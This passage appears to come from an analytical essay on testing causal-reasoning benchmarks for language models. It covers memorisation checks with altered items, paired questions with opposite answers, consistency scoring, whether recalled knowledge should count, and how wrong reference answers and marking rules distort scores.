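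A program can test memorisation more directly by changing the names and numbers in an item and recomputing the answer, since the task and its difficulty can stay nearly the same. If a model scores 95% on the published items and 80% on the new ones, it has probably memorised some of the published answers. A small gap is weaker evidence of reasoning, because the model may have learned the generator's patterns, as the work on CLadder suggests.

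The new versions must be no harder than the old ones. The author can check this by testing people, or an older model that has seen neither set. Kelly and colleagues wrote three variants of each original question, and the 12 best models' scores on the originals and variants differed by at most 4.5 points. Most of these models came out after the questions were written, so this comparison gives some idea of how large the gap can be without memorisation.

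When no program can compute the new answer, a benchmark author can use double counterfactual consistency, the method from *Better Think Thrice*. The model changes a question, then undoes the change, and should return to its first answer. On GSM8K, the small models scored lower on consistency than on accuracy, which the paper interprets as a sign of memorised answers.

But mismatches can have other causes. In one printed example, the model Phi-4 failed to undo its change properly, so it answered a different third question. The software compares answers as text, so it can reject equal numbers written differently. A model can also pass by repeating its first answer, so the test should use changes that affect the answer and require the second answer to differ from the first.

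### Pairs that must both be right

The last test uses pairs of questions that look alike but have opposite answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. Guessing "yes" or "no" at random then scores 25% on average instead of 50%, and always giving the same answer scores 0%.

The pairs can also distinguish between models with the same accuracy on single items. If a model gets 70% of single items right and its errors fall at random, it will get both items right in 49% of pairs and exactly one right in 42%. Another model might get both right in 40% of pairs and, in the other 60%, give both items the same answer because they share a cue. It gets one item right in each of those pairs, so its accuracy on single items is also 70%. Its higher share of pairs with exactly one right answer is a warning sign that it relies on the cue.

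*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses such pairs to detect models that rely on surface similarity. In one pair, the first question asks whether umbrella sales increase traffic jams during the monsoon, and the answer is no. The second asks whether the monsoon increases both, and the answer is yes. In other pairs the answers are reversed. For example, more typing practice increases typing speed during the week when a city sets its budget, but the budget week increases neither. This prevents the form of the question from revealing the answer.

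They put one question from each pair in the training set and the other in the test set. A model that copies the answer of the most similar training question will get every test question wrong. They then trained Llama-3.2-3B in several ways and tested it on 1,000 questions for each of three causal structures:

| Training | Common cause | Chain of causes | Common effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.9% | 61.2% | 62.9% |
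| Answers only | 52.4% | 63.9% | 65.5% |
| Reasoning steps and answers | 89.2% | 69.0% | 85.6% |
| The same, with the steps gradually left out of the training objective | 90.0% | 75.7% | 84.9% |

Wang, Zhu and Li take the low scores after answers-only training as evidence that matching surface patterns fails. But a model that relied on the misleading patterns would score close to 0%, and the trained model scored within three points of the untrained one. It seems to have learned very little from the answers.

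Models trained on reasoning steps may also score highly because they remember the causal structure from the training text instead of working it out. A typical step states that there is no causal path from one event to another, and the test question is about the same events. A second test set about entirely new events would show how much of the improvement carries over.

Another experiment inserted the same irrelevant passage before the reasoning steps in every training example. Accuracy fell by 16 points on average for the model trained on full reasoning steps, and by 9 points for the model trained with the steps gradually removed. The passage didn't change any causal relation, so part of what the models had learned depended on the form of the text.

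*Humanity's First Exam* takes the same idea further, using 136 families of four similar questions. Each model answers each question six times. The strictest score is the chance that all 16 answers are correct when four are chosen at random for each question in a family. If a model gets one of its six answers to a question wrong, the chance that four chosen at random are all correct falls to 5/15, or one third.

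The five leading models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged 85.8% on the strict score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strict score. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were scattered at random, its 97.8% on single attempts would give a strict score of 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%. Its actual strict score was 92.4%, because it failed a few questions almost every time and was nearly always right on the others. Benchmark authors should report these two kinds of failure separately. A question a model always gets wrong may be beyond its ability or have a wrong reference answer, while occasional errors show that the model is unreliable.

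These results are weak evidence about counterfactual reasoning, since only 8 of the 544 questions concern causes or counterfactuals. The benchmark also overstates how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed. The results also don't show that people are more consistent than models. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody had to answer all four versions four times.

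### Whether recalled knowledge should count

Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues collected 39 datasets and tasks for causal reasoning and argue that a model can solve many of them by recalling what it knows about the subject. They propose four criteria for a better benchmark, which they describe as desirable and not strictly necessary:

- The questions should concern interventions or counterfactuals, and correlation alone should not be enough to answer them.
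- The model should produce its own answer, because with a fixed list it can choose the option that most resembles the question.
- The author should be able to add further factors to a question while keeping the same causal structure.
- The content should be fictional or uninformative, so that the model can't look up the answer in what it has memorised.

They rate CLadder as perhaps the most advanced benchmark then available, but it doesn't fully meet the last criterion. A model may still recall which of two familiar variables causes the other, even when told to imagine a self-contained world.

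One objection is that people use knowledge when they reason about causes. A doctor who asks whether a patient would have recovered on another drug has to know what the drugs do. The story about the professor and the night sky needs outside knowledge too. Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues accept that causal reasoning requires knowledge, but they claim that knowledge isn't sufficient and that people could also answer a similar question about an invented world.

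The last criterion is therefore too strict if it excludes all real content. A model can use stored facts to answer a question whose answer is not stored, as in the question about the currency at Kinkaku-ji. How much knowledge to allow depends on what the author wants to claim. A test of medical advice should reward medical knowledge, while a test of whether a model can follow an unfamiliar causal system needs invented content.

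The other criteria also have drawbacks. Open answers remove the clues that a list of options can provide, but they are harder to mark. Adding factors doesn't always make a question harder. For example, CounterBench includes long chains in which a solver can skip to the end.

### When a right answer counts as wrong

All the tests so far check for scores that are too high. Wrong reference answers, unclear questions and strict marking can also make a capable model's score too low. If 10% of the reference answers in a yes-or-no benchmark are wrong, a perfect model scores 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time scores 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, and one that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. The errors lower both scores and shrink the gap between the models from ten points to eight.

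Yang, Shirvaikar and colleagues found an e-CARE item in which Mary sends her boyfriend a crying emoticon and he calls at once to comfort her. The model has to explain why. The reference explanation is only that emoticons are combinations of characters that represent emotions, which doesn't explain why he called. Researchers often score such explanations by counting the words they share with the reference, so a better answer, such as "he thought she was upset", would get almost no credit.

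In another e-CARE item, the task is to choose the effect of analysing the composition of the soil. The options are "He discovered many different elements" and "He did it", and the second may be unclear even to a careful reader. *Better Think Thrice* includes a question about whether 6 would be divisible by 2 if it were prime. Either answer is defensible because the premise is impossible.

A third version of CausalProbe, in which one to four options can be correct, shows how much scores depend on the marking rule. All the models did poorly when they had to select exactly the right set. A random guess would do this about 7% of the time if all 15 possible sets were equally likely. When the marking allowed models to miss correct options but not to choose wrong ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. This second rule is too generous, since a model can pass by choosing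 only the one option it is sure of. F1 is a reasonable compromise because it gives partial credit but penalises omissions.

A human baseline can reveal faulty items if someone examines the wrong answers. Kelly and colleagues had four people answer each of 315 original questions without calculators, search or AI tools. They got 80.3% right. A reviewer then went through the 248 wrong answers and attributed 244 to human error, such as skipping a letter in a list, and four to faulty questions. People were worst at logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. A low human score therefore does not always mean that a benchmark is faulty.

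The human baseline also missed many faults. Kelly and colleagues kept 251 families, each made up of a question and its variants, where at least three of the four people had answered the original question correctly. A separate audit then removed 115 of these families (46%) because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, marking problems or variants that had changed the task. Some of these faults were in the variants, which nobody in the human baseline had attempted.

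After this cleaning, Claude Fable 5.2 reviewed answers marked wrong and found that only about 3% might be acceptable. It didn't review answers marked right, so the review could raise a model's score but not lower it, and the 3% figure doesn't measure how often wrong answers received credit.

For a fairer review, an author can collect the items on which people disagree, along with those where several strong models give the same answer but it differs from the reference. The author also adds a random sample of undisputed items. Two reviewers then see each item with the competing answers in random order and without labels. They can choose one answer, accept both, or decide that the item doesn't contain enough information. The author corrects or removes the faulty items and rescores every model. Agreement among models is a reason to check an item, but it doesn't prove the reference wrong, because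 the models may share a mistake.
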